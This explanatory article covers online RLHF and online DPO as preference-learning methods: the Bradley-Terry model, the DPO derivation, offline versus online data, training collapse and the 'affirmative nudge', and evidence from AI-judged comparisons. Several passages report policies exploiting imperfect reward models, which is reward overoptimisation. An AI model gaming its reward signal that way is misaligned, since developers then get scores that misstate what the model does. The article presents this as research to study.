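# Online RLHF and Online DPO as Dueling-Bandit Problems, and Why They Can Waste Preference Queries

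## Learning from comparisons: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards responses like the winner. Developers apply these methods after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert adds that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

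RLHF and DPO also have online versions, which keep collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Both online versions are instances of the same learning problem, the contextual dueling bandit.

### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a prompt $x$ asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The prompt comes from a prompt distribution, the mix of requests on which the developer wants the model to do well. A language model is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over all possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model writes two candidate responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A preference oracle receives the prompt and both responses and returns one bit indicating which response is better. The oracle may be a human annotator, a learned scoring model or a language model acting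 as judge. Each request to the oracle is a query.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, treat the label as a random draw, so the same pair can get different verdicts on different occasions. Like most of the literature they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, a single number, and only the gap between two rewards affects the verdict:

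$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At a reward gap of 0, each response wins with probability 0.50. The better response wins with probability 0.73 at a gap of 1 and 0.95 at a gap of 3, so the first unit of reward adds 23 percentage points and the next two together add only 22.

Human preference labels are noisy enough to justify a probabilistic model such as Bradley-Terry. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, reports that two people comparing summaries from two good policies agreed 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one policy was clearly worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) took a 70-billion-parameter scoring model as the true reward and simulated 300,000 labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.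 In 33.6% of them, the response with the lower score was preferred.

Because the assumption gives every response a single number, it rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though human preferences may contain them.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF, in its usual form, first turns comparisons into a score. A reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$ is a network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra output layer, that maps a prompt and a response to a number. Training picks the parameters $\phi$ that make the observed labels most probable under Bradley-Terry. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each pair in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the loss is

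$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

When the reward model scores the preferred response 3 points higher than the other, the pair contributes 0.05 to this loss. The contribution is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 3.05 if the preferred response scores 3 points lower.

The second step looks for a policy that scores well without straying too far from where it began. The starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and the objective is

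$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

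This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer probability 0.8 and a better one 0.2, and the better answer's reward is higher by 1. The better answer's probability rises to 0.40 at $\beta = 1$, to 0.65 at $\beta = 0.5$, and to more than 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero however high its reward.

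Computing $Z(x)$ exactly is infeasible for a real language model because the sum runs over every possible response. RLHF therefore approximates the solution with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy towards responses with higher scores.

### How DPO skips the reward model

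DPO starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the term cancels on substitution. What remains is the probability of a label in terms of policies only. For a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, the part of the reward falls to $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. That quantity is the implicit reward. It is high for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference policy. Maximising the probability of the observed labels then gives the DPO loss:

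$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss again, with $\hat r_\theta$ in the place of $r_\phi$.

Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant affects neither the label probabilities nor the optimal policy. They conclude that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The equivalence is weaker in practice because, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*, it requires the implicit reward to be accurate for every response, whereas fitting a dataset makes it accurate, at best, on average over the kind of responses in the dataset.

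### Offline, iterative, online

So the source and timing of the responses in $\mathcal{D}$ matter. Collection is offline if all the comparisons arrive before training starts. In the original DPO recipe, for example, the developer samples pairs from the reference policy, labels them once, and then trains on them. Collection is iterative if the developer alternates between labelling and training for a few large rounds, each using responses from the newest model. It is online if the current policy supplies fresh pairs for labelling at every update.

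All of these methods can be ordered by how often they refresh the model that generates the responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a study from Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) let $s$ be the number of training updates between refreshes, so offline DPO has $s=\infty$ and online DPO has $s=1$. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on user requests, with a reward model as the oracle. They then measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, after correcting for length. The starting model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2%, DPO with $s=10$ 81.6%, and online DPO 83.1%. Refreshing every ten updates therefore achieved nearly all of online DPO's gain over offline DPO.

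"Online" has a second meaning in this literature. Song and colleagues count ordinary RLHF as online because PPO generates new responses throughout training, even when the reward model comes from a fixed set of human comparisons. By the definition above, the data in that case is offline, because human labellers receive no new pairs. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "offline" and "online" to describe whether fresh interaction continues, and "off-policy" and "on-policy" to describe whether the current model wrote the responses.

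### Why a fixed dataset runs out

Training changes the policy, which makes a fixed preference dataset less useful because its labels are for responses from the old policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a learned reward model. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the human labellers, smaller reward models were trained on its labels, and policies were optimised against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Training the reward models on more comparisons gave better gold scores and a milder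 decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in DPO and other methods that train no separate reward model, and fitted the same curve to them with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score.

DPO can assign the same loss to two policies even when one of them often produces responses that are absent from the data. Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B with probability one half each and never produces a third response, C. Every comparison in the dataset is then between A and B. One candidate policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Another gives A 0.3, B 0.2 and C 0.5, so half of its output is a response that nobody has judged. The DPO loss depends only on the odds of A against B relative to the reference, and those odds are three to two for both candidates, so their losses are identical on any dataset of this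 kind.

Song and colleagues turned a three-response example of this sort into a proof. Even if DPO's implicit reward nearly matches the true reward on the responses the reference policy produces, the remaining error allows the trained policy to put some probability on the third response. The reference policy gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. DPO therefore needs global coverage, which means that the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ must stay below some constant for every policy. For RLHF with a bounded reward model, the ratio need only be bounded for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference, because the penalty keeps the trained policy inside that region. This advantage is limited because the ratio can be enormous even there, and the guarantee for RLHF worsens in proportion to it.

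Language models never assign a response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite case is an idealisation. The difference hardly matters in a finite dataset, because a response with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy will almost certainly be missing from a hundred thousand pairs.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited data of the same kind may not fix this problem if the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly. The reward model that best fits the reference policy's responses is then generally not the one that best fits the responses of the policy 1,000 updates later, just as the best straight-line fit to one stretch of a curve is wrong for the next. The paper reweights the old comparisons by how much more likely the current policy is than the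 reference policy to produce each pair. This method needs no new labels and beat standard PPO and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But its error bound loosens as the largest weight grows, and reweighting cannot add pairs missing from the dataset.

Aouad and colleagues bound how much a policy can improve using a fixed dataset of comparisons. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the reference policy doesn't increase this gain. If this scaling is taken literally, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4. Their experiments over that range fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ very well ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model), though $\log M$ fits almost as well (0.990). Growth with $\sqrt{M}$ fits much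 worse (0.803). The theorem covers pairs chosen without any information about the rewards, and the paper leaves adaptive collection to future work.

### What a query costs

The direct way to fix missing coverage is to label responses from the current policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues for this because a dataset fixed in advance can hardly cover enough for the strongest models. Ackermann and colleagues also consider collecting new human labels, but they use reweighting instead because such labels are expensive and slow to obtain.

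Lambert describes a smaller contract for human preference data as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Paid annotation on this schedule is iterative at best, because a policy that changes at every update can't wait a week for labels. A deployed product can collect preferences faster, as ChatGPT does when it shows a user two answers and asks for a choice, but both answers have to be fit to show. Liu and colleagues call the volume of human feedback a major bottleneck in practice, which is why it is natural to measure efficiency in queries rather than training steps.

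Using a model as the oracle makes online collection practical, because it can supply labels in the middle of a training run using some computation. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject that synthetic data worked for this stage of training only once models of GPT-4's class arrived. GPT-4 was a passable judge in the summary comparison by Rafailov and colleagues, where it agreed with people 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, compared with 65% between two people. With the simpler instructions it also favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. More queries average out noise but not bias.

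Cheap queries also don't solve the coverage problem if the oracle is a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. Each further query reveals more about that model's scores, including its scores for responses that no person compared. Much of the research still uses such a model in place of people and counts each query as if a person had answered it. Gao and colleagues, for example, used one because human labels cost too much.

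## How online RLHF collects comparisons

Online RLHF collects comparisons in a repeated cycle. The developer draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current policy writes several responses, and the preference oracle compares two of them. The developer uses the new labels to update the reward model, then uses the reward model's scores to update the policy. The updated policy responds to the next batch of prompts.

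The number of comparisons per cycle ranges from 64 in the algorithm used as the main example below to tens of thousands in earlier work.

### From large rounds to small batches

Early versions used a few large rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* formalised the loop, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a recipe for applying it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each of their three rounds used 20,000 prompts. The newest policy generated sixteen responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, where a lower temperature favours more likely words. A reward model trained beforehand on public preference data ranked the responses, and the best and worst became a labelled pair. They then trained the policy with DPO on all the pairs collected so far.

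This method follows iterative RLHF only in its collection schedule, since the reward model never changes and DPO updates the policy. The schedule still helped, as the final model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval after length correction, compared with 22.5% for the team's offline DPO model.

Commercial developers had used similar rounds before. Dong and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its early work on Claude, compared responses from checkpoints saved at different stages of training, and that Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Both choices made the two responses in a pair less alike. They also cite an Anthropic measurement in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting policy did. Because a policy can move this far during RLHF, labels can go out of date during a long round, and Liu and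 colleagues suspect that using a few rounds with large batches wastes queries.

Shorter rounds would help, but they take much more compute if every round restarts training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, includes a "periodic" version of RLHF that collects 400 batches of 64 labels, or 25,600 labels, between updates. It then resets the reward model and the policy to their initial parameters and retrains both on everything collected so far. Going through 200,000 labels this way takes about eight retrainings, whereas retraining after every batch would take 3,125.

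Their online version keeps both models and adjusts each of them slightly after every batch. This makes 3,125 updates practical, but a policy that never restarts may not recover if it goes wrong.

### One cycle, step by step

In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, the policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model starts from the same network. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, serves as the oracle. It picks the preferred response in each comparison at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. The 200,000 training prompts include writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and science.

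One cycle of the online algorithm runs as follows.

1. The algorithm takes the next 64 prompts.
2. The policy writes sixteen responses to each, drawing every token from the five most probable candidates. In the final evaluation the policy always takes the single most probable token, but that rule would give sixteen identical responses here.
3. The algorithm picks two of the sixteen at random and sends them to the oracle, which makes 64 queries in all.
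4. The 64 verdicts give one gradient step on the reward model, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. The updated reward model scores the sixteen responses to each prompt. The policy takes a step using two pairs per prompt: the pair that the oracle compared, and the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
6. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the reward model scores them without any query to the oracle. The policy takes another step using the highest against the lowest score and the second-highest against the second-lowest.

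The oracle acts only in step 3. Its verdicts reach the policy through the reward model, even for the pairs it has just compared.

### The policy update

The rule for the policy steps is a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that makes an output more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. Lambert breaks REINFORCE into three factors: a positive step size, a reward minus some offset (the baseline), and the gradient of the output's log-probability. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, Asghari and colleagues compute

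$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\beta\sum_{\ell=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<\ell})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<\ell})\big).$$

The reward model estimates that $y$ would beat $y'$ with probability $p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y'))$. Subtracting one half makes the signal positive for the expected winner and negative for the expected loser. Every pair enters the update in both orders, so both responses get a signal. With a reward gap of 1 and $\epsilon=0$, the higher-reward response gets $+0.23$ and the lower-reward one gets $-0.23$.

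Because the signal depends on a probability, an outlying reward can't produce a huge update. Even an infinite reward gap gives a signal of only $\pm\tfrac12$. This limit is an advantage because *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, found that noisy or outlying rewards can destabilise RLHF when rewards are unbounded.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the signal is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

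The last term holds the policy near an "anchor", a second set of parameters $\bar\theta$ that trails behind the policy as a moving average:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\lambda\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{t+1},\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

If $\lambda$ were 0.99, the anchor would take 69 updates to absorb half of a lasting change in the policy. A moving anchor penalises fast changes in the policy, whereas the usual RLHF objective penalises distance from a fixed reference policy. A policy with a moving anchor can therefore end up anywhere if it drifts slowly enough. Here, $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor.

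The sum runs over the tokens of the response, comparing the anchor's whole next-token distribution with the policy's at each position. Unlike the divergence in the usual objective, this one averages over the anchor's distribution, so it mainly penalises the policy for giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the anchor. For example, if the anchor gives a token probability 0.5, that token contributes 0.35 to the divergence when the policy gives it 0.25, and 3.1 when the policy gives it 0.001.

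### Why training collapses

Without $\epsilon$, this kind of training improves the policy for some batches and then ruins it. Asghari and colleagues call this "tanking" and describe it as a common failure of earlier online RLHF algorithms. They tried keeping a checkpoint from before the decline and lowering the learning rate to postpone it, but both gave weaker policies than their own fix.

*Nemotron-Cascade* independently reports the same problem. Its RLHF runs tended to collapse early, and a KL penalty helped stabilise them. Averaging the loss over whole responses instead of tokens also helped, by limiting sudden growth in response length. The paper compares methods using each run's best checkpoint from before the collapse.

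Asghari and colleagues demonstrate a fix that works, but they don't establish what causes the problem. Other work supports two explanations, one about how policies learn from bad responses and the other about errors in the reward model.

Learning from bad responses is less stable because log-probability has a maximum at probability 1 but no minimum as probability approaches 0. Raising a response's probability from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.69 to its log-probability, while lowering it from 0.5 to one in a million subtracts about 13, and further updates can keep lowering it. A negative signal also doesn't specify which other responses should gain the probability taken from the bad one. If the policy samples from its own exact distribution, a response that becomes rare stops appearing in the data, which limits further updates against it. This limit is weaker when responses come from a different distribution.

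*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) tested this asymmetry. Its rule raises the log-probability of preferred outputs with weight $\alpha$, lowers that of rejected outputs with weight $1-\alpha$, and adds a KL penalty in the same direction as the one above. Asghari and colleagues describe their own rule as a variant of this one. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, learning from preferred actions alone worked at every penalty strength from 0 to 2. Learning from rejected actions alone could collapse quickly without the penalty and needed a strength above 1 to work well. Learning from both generally needed a strength above 0.5 to perform best.

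In a related experiment, *BAPO* (2025) varied which tokens could influence the policy. Including more low-probability tokens with positive signals improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy, which measures how varied a policy's output is. Including more low-probability tokens with negative signals had the opposite effects.

The explanation based on reward-model errors starts from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with a fixed reward model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also saw it when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a fixed reward model's rankings. The version that used both preferred and rejected responses learned fastest, but midway through training it got worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4. They attribute the decline to the model exploiting an imperfect reward model.

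Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that fresh labels can make such errors worse, even though the labels cover the responses that exploit them. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, but the standard policy update leaves out this influence. In their account, the policy settles on responses that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. They derive the missing gradient term and add an approximation of it to the policy's objective.

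In a small simulation with a known true reward, the standard policy first approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged on it. The standard policy was most likely to collapse when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. In a second experiment, answers to 817 questions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the correction were compared with those from a model trained with standard iterative RLHF. Excluding ties, the corrected model won 63% of comparisons when the correction used the oracle's preferences, and 55% when it used only changes in the reward model's scores. This experiment updated only the final layer of a small reward model, which may have made the failure it was meant to show more likely.

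### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. With $\epsilon=0.05$, for example, the signals in the pair with a reward gap of 1 change from $+0.23$ and $-0.23$ to $+0.28$ and $-0.18$. The difference between the two signals stays the same, but the negative signal is now weaker than the positive one. Any response with more than a 45% estimated chance of winning gets a positive signal, so in a near tie both responses do.

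This resembles the weighting in Abdolmaleki and colleagues' rule. When the reward model is certain of the winner, the two signals are $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ and $-(\tfrac12-\epsilon)$, which is their rule with $\alpha=\tfrac12+\epsilon$.

It's surprising at first that a constant should matter at all. If $y$ comes from the policy itself, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

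so a constant multiple of this gradient averages to zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) recalls this standard result and shows that it fails once the responses come from another distribution $\mu$. In that case the constant contributes $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, which is the gradient of ordinary supervised learning on samples from $\mu$.

The responses in this loop come from a different distribution. The policy samples only from its five likeliest tokens at each position, and most pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scored responses. The nudge therefore probably acts as mild imitation, keeping probability on responses the policy actually produces. Without it, training against a bad response can move probability to tokens outside the top five, which the policy never samples in this loop and the reward model therefore never scores.

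Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study such off-policy training with a REINFORCE rule whose signal is the reward minus an adjustable baseline. They prove that training improves the policy when the baseline is no higher than the expected reward, and they find that it benefits from giving more weight to good responses than to bad ones. If the reward is the estimated chance of winning, its average over both responses in a pair is one half. Asghari and colleagues' original rule uses one half as its baseline, the highest value the theorem allows, and the nudge lowers it to $\tfrac12-\epsilon$. The theorem doesn't cover Asghari and colleagues' whole algorithm, where the reward model and the opposing responses keep changing, but it helps explain why a small constant works.

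However, a small nudge does not guarantee stability in general. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that a baseline does so only when it is low enough to remove all negative signals, and that training then loses what the model could learn from bad responses. Here, removing all negative signals would require $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, and even a response certain to lose would get a signal of zero. The evidence for a much smaller value comes from Asghari and colleagues' own comparison, which used one family of models and a simulated oracle.

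Their result fits the explanation about bad responses better than the one about reward-model errors, because the constant is the same for every response and so contains no information about where the reward model is wrong. But the two explanations overlap. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar shift in off-policy training with a KL penalty and shows that the shift is equivalent to training against a deliberately pessimistic reward model. Lowering the baseline can therefore also protect a policy against rewards that are too high.

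### One label, many updates

In each cycle, the reward model scores 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. The algorithm forms 256 pairs from these responses and trains the policy on them. The oracle has compared only 64 of these pairs, one per query.

The reward model trains on each verdict for a single gradient step, but that step changes the parameters used to compute every later score, including scores for unrelated prompts. For example, a verdict on two explanations of why the sky is blue can slightly change the reward for clear explanations in general.

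This reuse depends on the reward model generalising well from the pairs the oracle has judged. Dong and colleagues conjecture that reward models usually generalise better than policies. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with the online algorithm described here. This result is consistent with the conjecture, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label reuse from other differences between the algorithms.

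Reusing the reward model also repeats its mistakes. If it overrates a style of answer, it does so in every pair where that style appears. Choosing the highest of sixteen scores makes this worse, since a response can come first either because it is good or because its score is too high.

Few oracle queries include these responses. Each query pairs two of the sixteen responses at random, so the highest-scored response appears in about one query in eight, and the highest and lowest appear together in about one in 120. The extra 64 prompts in each cycle get no queries. Much of what the policy learns therefore comes from extreme scores that have not been checked against the oracle.

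The reward model is a point estimate. It gives each response a single score with no measure of uncertainty, so the scores can't be used to tell which of them need testing. A response can score 2 whether the model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Another reward model could fit all the past labels equally well and still rank two new responses the other way round, but the online algorithm keeps only one model. The ordinary online loop has no step for finding the pair whose comparison would correct the reward model most. Asghari and colleagues have a further version that chooses pairs based on uncertainty instead of at random.

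## How online DPO collects comparisons

Online DPO follows the same cycle as online RLHF, but without a reward model. The current policy generates two responses, the preference oracle compares them, and the result is used to update the policy directly through the DPO loss.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed this loop with a language model as the oracle. Their policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 after supervised fine-tuning, and a large version judged its responses. One step runs as follows.

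1. The algorithm draws a prompt.
2. The policy writes two responses independently, at a sampling temperature of 0.9.
3. The oracle reads the prompt, both responses and a description of what makes a response good, then picks "1" or "2". Its choice can depend on which response comes first, so it judges the pair in both orders and the algorithm averages the scores.
4. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the DPO loss for this pair and moves on to a new pair.

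Each update used 128 queries, one per prompt. The model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 queries. Guo and colleagues point out that no single user could supply that many labels, and they call sample efficiency the main bottleneck to replacing the model judge with real users.

### What one label changes

With $y_w$ for the winner, $y_l$ for the loser and $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, as before, a descent step on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

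$$\Delta\theta=\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket raises the winner's log-probability, and the second lowers the loser's. The sigmoid in front weights the update by the probability of the opposite label under the implicit reward, so a label that contradicts the policy's current ranking has more effect than one that confirms it.

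At the first update the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 when the winner's implicit reward is ahead by 1, and to 0.05 when it is ahead by 3. If the loser is ahead by 3, the weight is 0.95. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used, a lead of 1 means the odds of the winner against the loser have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, since training began. The weight can therefore stay near 0.5 for a long time.

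If the two responses are identical, the two gradients in the bracket are equal and $\Delta\theta=0$, whichever copy the oracle prefers. The loss for such a pair is $\log 2$ under every policy, so the policy learns nothing from the query. Part of the gradient also cancels when two responses start the same way, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the tokens before the first difference contribute the same terms to both gradients. If two explanations of why the sky is blue differ only in their last sentence, only the tokens in that sentence contribute to the update.

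The step doesn't guarantee that the winner becomes more probable. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the two gradients, $w$ the weight and $\alpha$ a small step size. To first order,

$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\alpha\beta w\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\alpha\beta w\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The difference between these changes is $\alpha\beta w\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the winner's lead over the loser grows or stays the same. But if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's gradient is longer, both responses become less probable, the loser more so than the winner.

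The gradient above also treats the pair as fixed data, although the policy generated both responses. An exact gradient of the expected loss would include a second term for how the parameters affect which pairs appear. That term would make responses in high-loss pairs rarer, so the policy could lower its loss by generating fewer pairs that it ranks wrongly. Guo and colleagues leave this term out. *SAIL*, a later paper on online alignment, formulates the process as a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another, and then reduces it to a single-level method.

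### The early evidence for going online

The experiments that made the case for online training date from 2024 and used models that are now well behind the frontier. Guo and colleagues asked human raters to compare online DPO with offline DPO on three tasks. The raters preferred the online model's output to the offline model's by 64% to 8% on summarisation, 59% to 20% on helpfulness, and 60% to 4% on harmlessness, with ties in the rest. IPO and SLiC, two other losses for training directly on preferences, gained about as much or more from online training. Offline DPO's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 training updates, while online DPO's kept rising.

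In these comparisons, the offline models learned from human labels on old responses, while the online models learned from a large model's labels on fresh ones, so both the labeller and the responses differed. When Guo and colleagues used smaller judges on the summarisation task, much of online DPO's advantage disappeared. As evaluated by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large judge, 47% with a small one and 36% with a judge the same size as the policy. The result was better on the helpfulness task, where a policy trained by a judge smaller than itself still beat offline DPO 59% of the time. The quality of the judge therefore accounts for a good part of the headline results.

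Sharma (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, raises a related objection to learning from AI feedback. Typical pipelines used a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the fine-tuning examples and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, to judge responses. Nearly all of the improvement from the reinforcement-learning step came from this mismatch, and plain supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing pipelines. Guo and colleagues didn't test the corresponding alternative of fine-tuning the small PaLM model on the large one's answers.

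*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) ran a cleaner test by giving the online and offline methods the same labels. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model produced these by relabeling four public datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labels. The online method first trained a preference model of the same size on them, then used that model to judge the policy's own fresh responses. Both used the IPO loss, which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error.

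The online policies still reached higher peak win rates on all four datasets and generally did better at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. The gap was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline method but used one fixed setting online, which makes the online advantage more convincing.

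To find out why, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The shuffled data contained the same responses as the online run, but on most datasets training on it worked hardly better than training on the original offline data. The exception was a dataset of chatbot conversations, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped only when the order became much more random. It was therefore enough for the pairs to come from a fairly recent version of the policy, as Lanchantin and colleagues later found when they refreshed the generating model only every ten updates.

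Better responses didn't close the gap either. In one test, the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, wrote both responses in every pair, and the gold model labelled them. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised model. A policy learns little from comparing two excellent responses if it would rarely write either. Offline training worked better when the starting policy wrote at least one of the responses.

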